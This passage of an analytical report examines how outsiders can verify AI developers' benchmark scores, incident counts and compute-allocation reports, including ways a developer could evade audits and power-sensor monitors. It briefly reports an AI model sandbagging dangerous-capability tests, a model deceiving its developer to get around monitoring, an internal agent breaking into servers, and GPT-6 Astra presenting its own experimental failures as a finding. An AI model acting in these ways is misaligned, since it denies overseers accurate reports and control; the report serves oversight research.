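Epoch AI's comparison used the larger kind of error, so it was a lenient test. If GPT-5 behaved like the model in this example, the gap of 1.2 points would be unremarkable for a single OpenAI run, but too large to be chance if OpenAI also averaged 16 runs. Even then, OpenAI might just have used a different prompt. Scores may also vary more than in the example, since Epoch AI saw gpt-oss scores vary by about six points with the same set-up.

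Comparing the answers question by question is better still. Suppose the developer's run got 168 questions right and the outsider's got 162. If the runs disagreed on 12 questions, with the developer's run right on nine and the outsider's on three, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If they disagreed on only six and the developer's run was right on all of them, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 3%. The outsider can also check the disagreements for causes, such as answers that were cut off or that the scoring software misread.

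This comparison requires both sides to keep and share each answer. Epoch AI publishes logs of most of its GPQA runs, and if a developer did the same, anyone could make the comparison.

### When the tested model is not the released one

In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released for download later ranked far lower. As with Volkswagen's laboratory tests, the score was real but did not reflect what customers got. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted the scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

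The same month, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after OpenAI had claimed more than 25%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, allowed more computing for each answer, or run a different set of problems, since one version of FrontierMath had 180 and another 290. The Arc Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every version the public could use had less computing power than the one it tested.

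Nobody had to invent a number in either case. An outsider can catch such a switch by testing the released version, but only if the developer says exactly which version it tested. The benchmark's version matters as well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second edition of FrontierMath in June that showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, so a score from one edition cannot confirm a score from the other.

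### Tests where a low score suits the developer

Developers also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers. The concern with these tests is that a developer will put too little effort into getting the model to show what it can do.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, a developer that lets it try once will usually record a failure, while someone who lets it try 50 times has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one success.

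Tools can matter as much. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. The older Opus 4.1 did better with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code, so a tester cannot assume that one scaffold will give every model its highest score.

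Weak elicitation has affected tests of dangerous abilities too. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gave models tools such as a debugger and scored far higher on Meta's own hacking tests than Meta had. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a June 2025 post, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were underestimating their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell by how much. Anthropic had said that its scores on one set of tasks were not directly comparable with METR's. The post guessed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and called on the company to explain the difference.

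An outsider's higher score is stronger evidence against the developer's result here than a lower score is on an ordinary benchmark. If an outsider gets the model to complete a task that the developer said it could not do, without accidentally giving away the answer, the developer's conclusion is wrong. If both fail, that proves much less about what the model can't do. METR found in 2024 that o1-preview did no better than the best public models METR had tested, but could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. As METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains, nobody can prove that a better elicitation technique doesn't exist.

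Public versions of models often refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider may measure how often a model refuses rather than what it can do. Testing what it can do usually requires a version without the safeguards that cause refusals, which only assessors with inside access can get.

Some of the older disputes are over. Testers used RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research engineering tasks, to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of its time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time in METR's released logs, so better elicitation could add almost nothing. Developers also now publish some outside results alongside their own. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical report Anthropic released with the model in November 2026, includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

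### Results that a rerun cannot check

Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they can't use. Developers sometimes give evaluators early access, but the model may change afterwards. The American and British government AI safety institutes tested a version of o1 before its release and warned that an updated version might produce different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Outsiders also can't check results from private tests. OpenAI's hallucination rate for Astra came from an internal benchmark, and two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's system card did not give the number of test items. There is a good reason to keep questions private, though, because a model that has seen them in training can score well from memory.

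Rerunning a test can't show whether leaked questions raised a model's score, because they would raise the new score too. To look for a leak, METR gave DeepSeek-V3 the original GPQA Diamond questions, a paraphrased version, and 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. The model did about equally well on all three, and METR concluded that leaked questions probably had not affected its score. The unpublished questions are weak evidence by themselves, because at 60% correct the standard error on 18 questions is about 11.5 percentage points. The paraphrased set is larger, but a model might still recognise a reworded question if it had memorised the original.

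Testers can also change a task so that a memorised solution fails. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes describes asking models to build a language model without division or exponentiation.

Rerunning a test also will not fix errors in the test itself. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites SWE-bench Verified as the most visible case of wider problems with leaked questions and wrong answer keys. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, judged one sound and three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

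Outsiders also cannot check results that a developer never announces. According to the June 2025 post, Amazon said it had done some adversarial testing of its Nova models but shared no results. A developer can also run the same test repeatedly and publish only the best score. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.1 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.3 points above the true average, and the best of ten about 1.7. Picking the best run could therefore explain the entire 1.1-point average excess in Epoch AI's comparison, but so could chance or a slightly better prompt. Developers could remove this doubt by stating in advance how many runs they will do and publishing all of them.

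### Benchmark scores and real work

An outsider can confirm a model's benchmark scores and still learn little about whether it can do a job. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested in the November round met those standards. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

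*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the previous round, in October, with an average of 65%. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplies the experiment and requires only the answer would not expose that mistake.

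Epoch AI's percentages also need careful interpretation. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the grading criteria, not that the model could do 65% of the job. The work on every October task would have needed revision or been rejected. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so the results may not apply to other kinds of office work. Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If they keep removing tasks that models can already do, the average could stay near 65% even as Epoch AI hands over more of its work to AI.

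## Checking incident counts

Outsiders can't rerun an incident as they can a benchmark, so to check a developer's incident count, they need a record that someone else made at the time.

A reported count depends on how many harms occurred, what share of them the developer detected, and what share of those it chose to call incidents. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 1,000 harms in a year. If its developer detects 10% of them and decides that half of those meet its definition of an incident, it reports 50. If the number of harms stays the same the next year but the developer detects 20% of them, it reports 100, and if it then stops looking, it will soon report none.

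### Why a count rises or falls

The number of reports of child sexual exploitation depends heavily on detection and definitions. Online companies in the United States must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. In December 2020 an EU privacy rule stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports for EU countries fell by about 58% until lawmakers allowed scanning again. Abuse itself is very unlikely to have fallen that far. The ban returned in April 2026, and in July the Council of the EU announced that it would lift the ban, so European counts for 2026 will probably dip too.

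A wider legal duty to report can raise incident counts. In 2024 the REPORT Act required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a rise that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children attributes directly to the Act.

Amazon's reports reflected a change in how it detected abuse images, and they carried a misleading label. In the first half of 2025 it sent NCMEC 380,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, and news coverage treated them as a surge in AI-made images. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains in a *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had scanned the data it used to train its models and found matches with known abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-made material. It had also set its scanner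 to flag doubtful matches, so many of the reports were probably false alarms. The public misunderstood the figure for six months, although nobody had miscounted the reports.

### OpenAI's reports to NCMEC

OpenAI publishes how many reports it sends NCMEC every half-year, and how many images, videos and other pieces of content they contain.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
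| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose 79-fold between the first two periods, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold. The average report contained more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so part of the increase came from how OpenAI divided content among reports. Varner (2025) gives other causes in *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled in a year, and OpenAI said it had expanded its capacity to review cases and added more ways to upload images.

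OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that reports grew 69% in the latest year. This rise is easier to explain because OpenAI's count of weekly users also grew about 40%, from just over 700 million to nearly 1 billion. Reports per user therefore rose by only about 20%.

NCMEC keeps the second-party record and publishes a yearly count for each company, which an analyst can compare with the sum of OpenAI's two half-year totals. For the first half of 2025, Pfefferkorn cites a New York Times article that attributed 75,000 reports to OpenAI, which matches OpenAI's 75,027 after rounding. The article used NCMEC's data for its overall totals, but Pfefferkorn does not say where the OpenAI figure came from. If the newspaper got it from OpenAI, the match does not independently confirm OpenAI's count.

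NCMEC's totals allow a rougher check. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in that half-year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, which leaves 105,000 from everyone else. OpenAI's reported figure of 75,027 is consistent with that total. If OpenAI marked all its reports as AI-related, it could not have sent more than 105,000.

A full-year comparison could still show a small gap without any misreporting. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about one user or image, and that its count includes supplements to earlier reports. If NCMEC attached a supplement to the original report instead of counting it separately, OpenAI's total would be higher than NCMEC's. A report sent late on 31 December might also be counted in different years in the two records.

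*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) compares 27 yearly counts from seven other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Reddit, with NCMEC's. Almost all were within 5% of NCMEC's count, and Reddit's matched exactly in four of five years. For OpenAI, a 5% gap in the first half of 2025 would be about 3,750 reports. NCMEC's record can therefore reveal much smaller misstatements than app-store estimates of ChatGPT's audience can.

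Grimm also found that companies tended to report fewer cases than NCMEC received, though the tendency was very small but statistically significant. Grimm attributes this to human bias, but software that sends the same report twice could also produce it, since NCMEC might count both copies and the company only one.

Discord's figures were much further from NCMEC's, at between 34% and 83% of them, but Discord was counting accounts, and one account can be the subject of several reports. A chart in its first report was labelled "H2 2020 NCMEC Reports", though the text underneath explained that the figures were for accounts.

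Grimm, a former Meta employee who is very critical of the company, checked Meta's figures using only data from Meta. Meta does not publish its number of reports to NCMEC, but every quarter it released a file of current and past figures on how it enforced its rules. On average, 3.6% of the past entries differed from the previous file, and Meta never acknowledged the changes. The accounting firm EY had reviewed one quarter and found Meta's controls effective, although 27 of that quarter's 2,192 entries did not match the earlier file. Anyone who saves a developer's old incident reports can make the same comparison.

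### What a matching count leaves out

Even a perfect match shows only that OpenAI sent the reports it says it sent. US law requires a company to report abuse material it knows about but not to search for it, as Coffren (2025) of NCMEC explained to the Senate. In 2023, Apple, which does not scan for abuse images, filed 267 reports, while WhatsApp filed 1.4 million even though encryption limits what it can scan. Apple's count could match NCMEC's exactly and still reveal almost nothing about how much abuse material its customers store. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using its figures to judge how much exploitation takes place on a particular platform.

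A better detector could lower OpenAI's count. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, which it estimated would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If a company reported every flagged image without review, switching to such a tool would nearly halve its count without changing how many abusive images it found. An analyst who sees OpenAI's count change in 2027 should ask which tool it used and how many flags its reviewers rejected.

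The count also doesn't measure whether the reports are useful. The Record quotes NCMEC's complaint that large technology companies "regularly tout the number of reports they submit" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked the information needed to locate the offence. They include Amazon AI Services, X.AI and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot Character.AI. OpenAI is not on the list. NCMEC reads the reports, so it can check their quality, which an outsider with only two totals can't do.

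### Weaker records of incidents

Most kinds of AI incident have no equivalent of NCMEC, so an analyst has to use records made for other purposes. Each of these records misses some kinds of incident more than others.

| Record | What it tends to catch | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Visible harms from released products | Editors rely heavily on news coverage, often in English |
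| Complaints to regulators | Harms that upset or cost a consumer | Few people know where to complain, and publicity brings a surge |
| Court filings | Serious harms with an identifiable victim | Cases take years, and private settlements hide others |
| Outage trackers | Sudden failures that many users notice | Popular services get more reports, and users may blame a chatbot for a network fault |
| Security-flaw registers | Flaws in software that customers install | Counts follow researchers' effort, and developers can fix their own servers without an entry |
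| Press reports | Unusual or shocking cases at famous companies | Reporters lose interest when a type of harm becomes familiar |

The AI Incident Database, one of the best known of its kind, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues reviewed it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). They note that this database and similar projects cover tangible harms from released systems but do not track vulnerabilities or near misses.

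One of these records can also lead to others. A lawsuit produces news stories, which lead to a database entry and perhaps more complaints. Five sources that mention the same case may all derive from one court filing, so an analyst should trace each entry to its origin before treating the sources as independent.

Users could complain directly to the developer, but they have little reason to keep complaining if nobody answers, whereas São Paulo's shoppers could win money by checking their receipts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025. It used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* says that OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks, which did not identify the report it was answering. OpenAI may have read and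 logged the other 19 without replying. A regulator could find out by filing 20 test complaints and asking to see them in the developer's log. If only 12 were there, the developer's count of user complaints would probably be far too low.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can show roughly how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and tag some, release them, and see how many fish in a later catch have tags.

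Suppose a developer lists 60 incidents for a year and an outside group lists 45, with 15 on both. Together they have seen 90. The developer caught 15 of the outside group's 45, or a third. If it also caught a third of all the other incidents, its 60 are a third of the total, which would be 180. This simple calculation tends to come out too high when the lists are short, so statisticians often use the Chapman formula:

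estimated total = (developer's list + 1) × (outside list + 1) / (number on both + 1) − 1

The estimated total is 61 × 46 / 16 − 1, or about 174 incidents, so roughly 84 are missing from both lists. The standard error is about 30, so the total could plausibly be between 117 and 232.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
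- The analyst can tell when two entries describe the same event.
- Appearing on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

Famous cases violate the last two assumptions. A death that makes national news will probably be on both lists, while a minor injury may be on neither. Famous cases increase the overlap, which makes the lists look more complete than they are and lowers the estimate of the total.

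Suppose 10 of the 15 shared incidents were so famous that nobody could have missed them. The analyst can set them aside and apply the formula to the rest, which leaves 50 on the developer's list, 35 on the outside list and five on both. The estimate is then 305, or 315 with the famous cases added back. That is far above 174, but it is based on only five matches and has a standard error of about 100. The analyst could reasonably conclude that the developer missed most incidents, but not that there were 315.

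Errors can also push the estimate up. If the developer removes names and dates and the analyst fails to recognise five of the 15 matches, the estimate rises from 174 to 254. The estimate also rises if victims who settle privately with the developer never go to the press, because each list then contains cases that are unlikely to appear on the other. A third list would help show whether two of the lists overlap more than chance would predict, but adding lists does not help with incidents that could never have appeared on any of them.

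### How Cruise's incomplete crash report came to light

Self-driving cars are a useful precedent because a crash on a public street leaves police reports, hospital records and witnesses. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These counts also depend on which crashes companies detect. NHTSA cautions against comparing companies by their totals, partly because only some cars automatically send crash data to the manufacturer.

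On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not told them about the dragging aloud.

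Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

Comparing crash counts would not have exposed the omission, since Cruise's records and the police's would both have shown one crash. It came out because two agencies compared what they knew about the same event. For the most serious incidents, a regulator should therefore compare accounts of what happened as well as the counts.

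### California's reports and incidents inside a company

Outsiders do not yet have an incident count to check under California's SB 53, because the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Until then, developers' reports go only to the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has instructions for submitting them confidentially. According to the National Law Review, the state's attorney general will also begin publishing anonymised annual reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures.

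Officials could match the individual reports behind these summaries, since each developer's report must give the date and nature of the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state may share reports with the federal government and other appropriate agencies, which would allow the kind of comparison that exposed Cruise's omission.

The two-list estimate will probably be of little use to California at first, because the law's narrow definition may produce only a handful of reports. If developers reported four incidents and members of the public three, the formula would give a total of 19 with no matches, nine with one match and about six with two, so a single mistaken match could cut the estimate by more than half.

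Some incidents that SB 53 covers may leave no trace outside the company. A model could deceive its developer to get around monitoring during internal work, and only the employees who read the logs would know. The same is true of a dangerous ability that engineers discover and remove before release, or a failed attempt to steal a model's weights. If an internal AI agent broke into another company's server, the victim would have its own logs, but if the agent broke into its developer's server, no outside party would have a record.

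Employees and auditors with inside access are the main sources for such cases, and an auditor can only find what the developer logged. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share information about risks and safety incidents, including near misses, with the government and one another. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' reports, which would give them a reason to come forward. A developer might still report only minor incidents to get access, and the other members would have no independent record of the serious ones it withheld.

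## How a developer could evade the checks and what limits evasion

A developer that reports its minor incidents and withholds the serious ones is deceiving its regulator. Most gaps between a report and an outside record have more ordinary causes, such as honest errors and favourable definitions, so an analyst has to distinguish these from deliberate falsification.

### Error, favourable definition or false report

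Repeating the developer's calculation helps explain a discrepancy, as it does with methane reports. Suppose a cloud provider's log shows that a training run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the developer reported 0.9 × 10^26. If the analyst applies the developer's own definition and also gets 0.9 × 10^26, the developer followed its definition, though the figure may still mislead. If the analyst gets 1.2 × 10^26, the report is wrong, and the analyst needs to find out whether anyone at the company knew.

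Honest mistakes tend to fall in both directions, with some helping the developer and others hurting it. If a developer made ten unrelated judgement calls while preparing a report, and each was equally likely to help or hurt it, all ten would help it only about once in 1,000 times. Such a pattern suggests that the developer picked definitions to suit itself, though that may be legal. A definition that the developer adopted the month before a run crossed a legal threshold is also more suspicious than one it had used for years.

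Proof of falsification usually comes from inside the company, such as messages showing that staff knew the true figure or logs that someone edited afterwards. An outside estimate can rarely prove intent, however much it differs from the reported figure.

### Strategies and the signs they leave

A developer can lower its reported compute by having another organization do some of the work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an outside company that generates training data with AI and sends it back to the developer. An affiliate in another country could do the same. The arrangement leaves contracts, payments and data transfers as evidence, and the developer's models may improve faster than its reported compute would explain.

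A developer can also split one training run into several jobs that each fall below a threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, proposes a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. A series of jobs just under the threshold, each starting from the last one's results, would be an obvious sign of splitting. However, a provider sees only the jobs on its own chips, so a regulator may have to combine several providers' records.

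User counts are especially easy to change by redefining who counts as a user. The sign of this is a jump in the reported figure that doesn't appear in any independent data, often when the developer stops publishing figures under the old definition. A regulator can fix the definition in advance and, whenever it changes, require figures under both the old and new definitions for at least one reporting period. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, counts definitions among the critical and most annoying parts of nuclear verification.

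If a developer knows which data outsiders check, it can make its report fit them. Suppose it reports the power capacity of five data centres, and analysts' published estimates have the logarithmic error of 0.26 described earlier. An honest figure has about a 15% chance of falling within 5% of the estimate, so the chance that all five do is about 1 in 13,000 if the errors are independent. Agreement that close suggests the developer copied the estimates or the analysts relied on the developer's statements. Another sign of evasion is a correction to a figure outsiders check that is offset by a change to one they don't, as when Ecuadorian companies raised their declared costs along with their revenue.

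Developers can also influence the people who supply the evidence. Brundage and colleagues write that when evaluators use non-public information, developers can substantially affect the timing and scope of the assessment and whether it is published. This influence matters most for safety test results. Signs of it include a developer changing evaluators after a bad result and assessments appearing only when favourable. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry.

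A developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by having AI systems review the developer's research for signs of such training and by briefly training the model on the tested tasks. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. Auditors also need to confirm that they tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside a secure part of the chip that can show whether the model's code and weights match those in use.

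Finally, a developer can reduce its incident count by discouraging users or staff from reporting. If the count falls after the complaint form becomes harder to find, while lawsuits and complaints to regulators keep rising, the fall probably does not reflect greater safety. Employment contracts may also punish staff for speaking to officials.

### Compute-allocation reports under pressure

Developers would be especially tempted to manipulate their reports of how they divide their compute if a law limited one of the categories. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a limit on "capabilities" work, meaning training and research that make models more able. Developers would report their totals, perhaps every two weeks, under the logging and auditing scheme described earlier. The developer in their example uses 66% of its compute for capabilities before any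 limit. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a 15% cap.

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of these reports would not withstand the pressure a cap would create. They worry most about developers using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, because both can happen without explicit deception. For example, if safety projects get chips more quickly, researchers will learn to describe their work as safety research, even if no executive orders a false report.

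According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor must check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the developer has no other compute out of sight. The first check does not help with the second. Suppose a developer's logs correctly show that 15% of its compute goes to capabilities, but a partner secretly does capabilities work for it using compute equal to another 10% of the logged total. The true share is then 25 parts in 110, or about 23%.

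Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even under significant pressure. This would require auditors to know about nearly all the compute a developer uses, detect altered or missing logs, and classify jobs correctly even when staff describe them misleadingly. The estimate is a forecast about a new scheme, not a measured error rate. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

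How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a developer reporting 15% could be using 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% above the 15% cap.

Even the larger error would leave most of the slowdown in place, since a cut from 66% to 21% is 88% as large as the intended cut to 15%. But it could also hide a large training run. For a developer with a million H100-equivalents, the difference of 6 percentage points is 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 56 days in 16-bit format at 35% utilisation. The reports could therefore show that a developer had slowed down overall, but not that it had no secret project of that size. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly objects that totals such as the split between training and running models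 reveal little about covert development.

A developer under pressure would push the error in the same direction every time, so a regulator could lower the cap on reported capabilities work to 9% to keep the true share below 15%. Honest developers would then lose compute they were entitled to use.

Dean and Larsen also propose that each report describe a random sample of projects, for example 30, from the category of research that does little for capabilities, with projects chosen in proportion to their compute. In their example of a developer that has slowed down, this category takes 11% of compute. If the developer hid capabilities projects using 1% of its total compute in this category, the sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

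Auditors would still have to recognise the disguised projects. If they recognised only one in ten, the chance of catching any in a given sample would fall to 24%. Repeating the sample every two weeks would help if each project gave them an independent chance of noticing, but a description that fools them once will probably fool them again. Reading the code and interviewing staff would therefore help more than doubling the sample. Samples from the developer's logs would also miss any work that a partner does elsewhere.

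### Making a false report fit several records

Overlapping records make falsification harder because the developer has to keep them consistent. Suppose a developer falsely reports 6% of its compute as serving customers when it was used for capabilities, raising the customer share from a true 51% to 57%. This overstates the chip-hours used for customers by about 12%. Customers' bills, traffic leaving the data centre, the daily pattern of power use and employees' accounts may all be inconsistent with the claim, and the developer controls only some of these.

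If the categories must add up to an independently known total, the developer can't simply leave out the hidden work. It has to report those chip-hours under another category, and the auditor can check the category that grew. However, the chip-hours needed to serve customers vary with the model and the length of its answers. If the auditor knows the chip-hours needed per token only to within 20%, a 12% excess in the chip-hours reported for serving customers will not be noticeable.

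Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- Security features built into AI chips could record traces of what the chips do.
- Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
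- Inspectors could interview staff.
- National intelligence agencies could gather their own evidence.

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for agreements between countries, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. A full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own. A cheater would therefore have to produce chip records, network data and power readings that all supported the same false account, and everyone who knew the truth would have to keep quiet.

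The whistleblower and interview layers need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect determined cheaters to be able to get around the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement, so the outside data now available for checking compute fall well short of their design.

Sensors have since improved, at least in small experiments. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing to an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training models or running finished ones. A statistical model fitted to permitted work flagged anything that didn't match it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When prohibited training alternated with permitted work, the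 model detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a separate sensor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which should work for a large training run.

The monitor's reliability depends on the recording it learns from. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised the alarm during almost all idle time, so the fault was obvious. But if the operator trained a model while making the recording, the monitor could classify hidden training as normal and raise no alarm. An inspector therefore needs to control the recording of permitted work as well as the sensor.

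Unannounced checks prevent a developer from preparing for a known date. If inspectors visited a data centre on 12 random days a year, at least one visit would fall within a 56-day training run about 86% of the time. The visits would achieve little if the developer had enough warning to pause the run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, part of a proposed international agreement, combines random inspections with visits to sites that a country suspects. Evidence found at one site of a distributed operation might expose the others.

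Whistleblowers are most useful when a deception needs many people. If 50 employees know about a false report and each has an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five employees, it is 10%. Automation may weaken this check by reducing the number of people who need to know.

The 2% figure depends partly on how safe employees feel reporting problems. Baker and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company reportedly suppressed whistleblowers. Confidential channels, protection against dismissal, and a ban on employment contracts that forbid speaking to the regulator would help. An employee's report can also direct auditors to records they would not otherwise have requested.

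### Three checks that each miss 40% of false reports

Suppose a regulator has three independent checks, and each misses a false report 40% of the time. That is a realistic rate, since the single outside estimate in the earlier worked example missed a doubled figure 37% of the time. The chance that all three miss is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or about 6%. (This is a probability of missing a false report, unlike Dean and Larsen's 6%, which is the size of an error.)

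If two checks use data from the same supplier, they will tend to fail together. For example, if a panel of phones over-represents a chatbot's users, every audience estimate based on it would be too high, so two such estimates could both fail to expose an inflated user count.

| How the first two checks fail | Both of them miss | All three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 16% | 6.4% |
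| With a correlation of 0.5 | 28% | 11.2% |
| Always together | 40% | 16% |

In the last row, the regulator uses three checks but gets only as much protection as two would give. If all three depended on the same supplier and always failed together, they would miss 40% of false reports, the same as one check alone.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, at least one of three independent checks will flag about 14% of them. A regulator that acted only when at least two checks flagged a report would cut false alarms to about 0.7%, but it would miss 35% of false reports. It could instead treat a single flag as a reason to collect more evidence, as in the two-round test described earlier.

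These calculations assume that a false report goes undetected only by chance. But a developer that knows how all three checks work may be able to choose a false figure that passes all of them.

### Should regulators publish their checks?

Publishing a check can help developers fake figures that pass it. In Ecuador, for example, many companies declared exactly the revenue that the tax authority had shown them. A developer that knows a regulator will flag a user count more than 1.8 times an app-store estimate can safely inflate its figure by half. Benchmarks have the same problem, which is why the AI Futures Project recommends including some private ones.

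But a developer can't contest a check it isn't allowed to see. If an analyst mistakes one kind of cooling equipment for another, as Epoch AI once did, the developer may be the only one that can correct it. The public can't tell whether a secret method is sound or whether the regulator applied it equally to every company. An official could also change a secret threshold to spare a favoured developer.

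Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, but also to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors. A regulator can do both by publishing its definitions, methods and thresholds but keeping its sample, such as the dates whose logs it will examine, secret until the reporting period ends. The regulator could deposit the list of dates with a court beforehand, so that a developer could later confirm that nobody had chosen the dates to make the developer look bad.

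This arrangement works well for logs, invoices and site visits, where preparing for every possible sample takes almost as much work as reporting honestly. It works less well for satellite images and app-store estimates, because the developer can often buy the same data and run the published test on its own report before filing it. For those streams, the regulator would do better to add a source that the developer can't consult than to hide the formula.

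## Getting the outside data and acting on a mismatch

Data that a developer can't see or change are often hard for a regulator to get too. Anyone can download a Eurostat survey, but Apple has no reason to share its download records with outsiders, and only Anthropic can say which of its computing jobs were safety research.

### Four kinds of access

| Who can get the data | Examples | Main cost | Typical delay | Main obstacle |
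|---|---|---|---|---|
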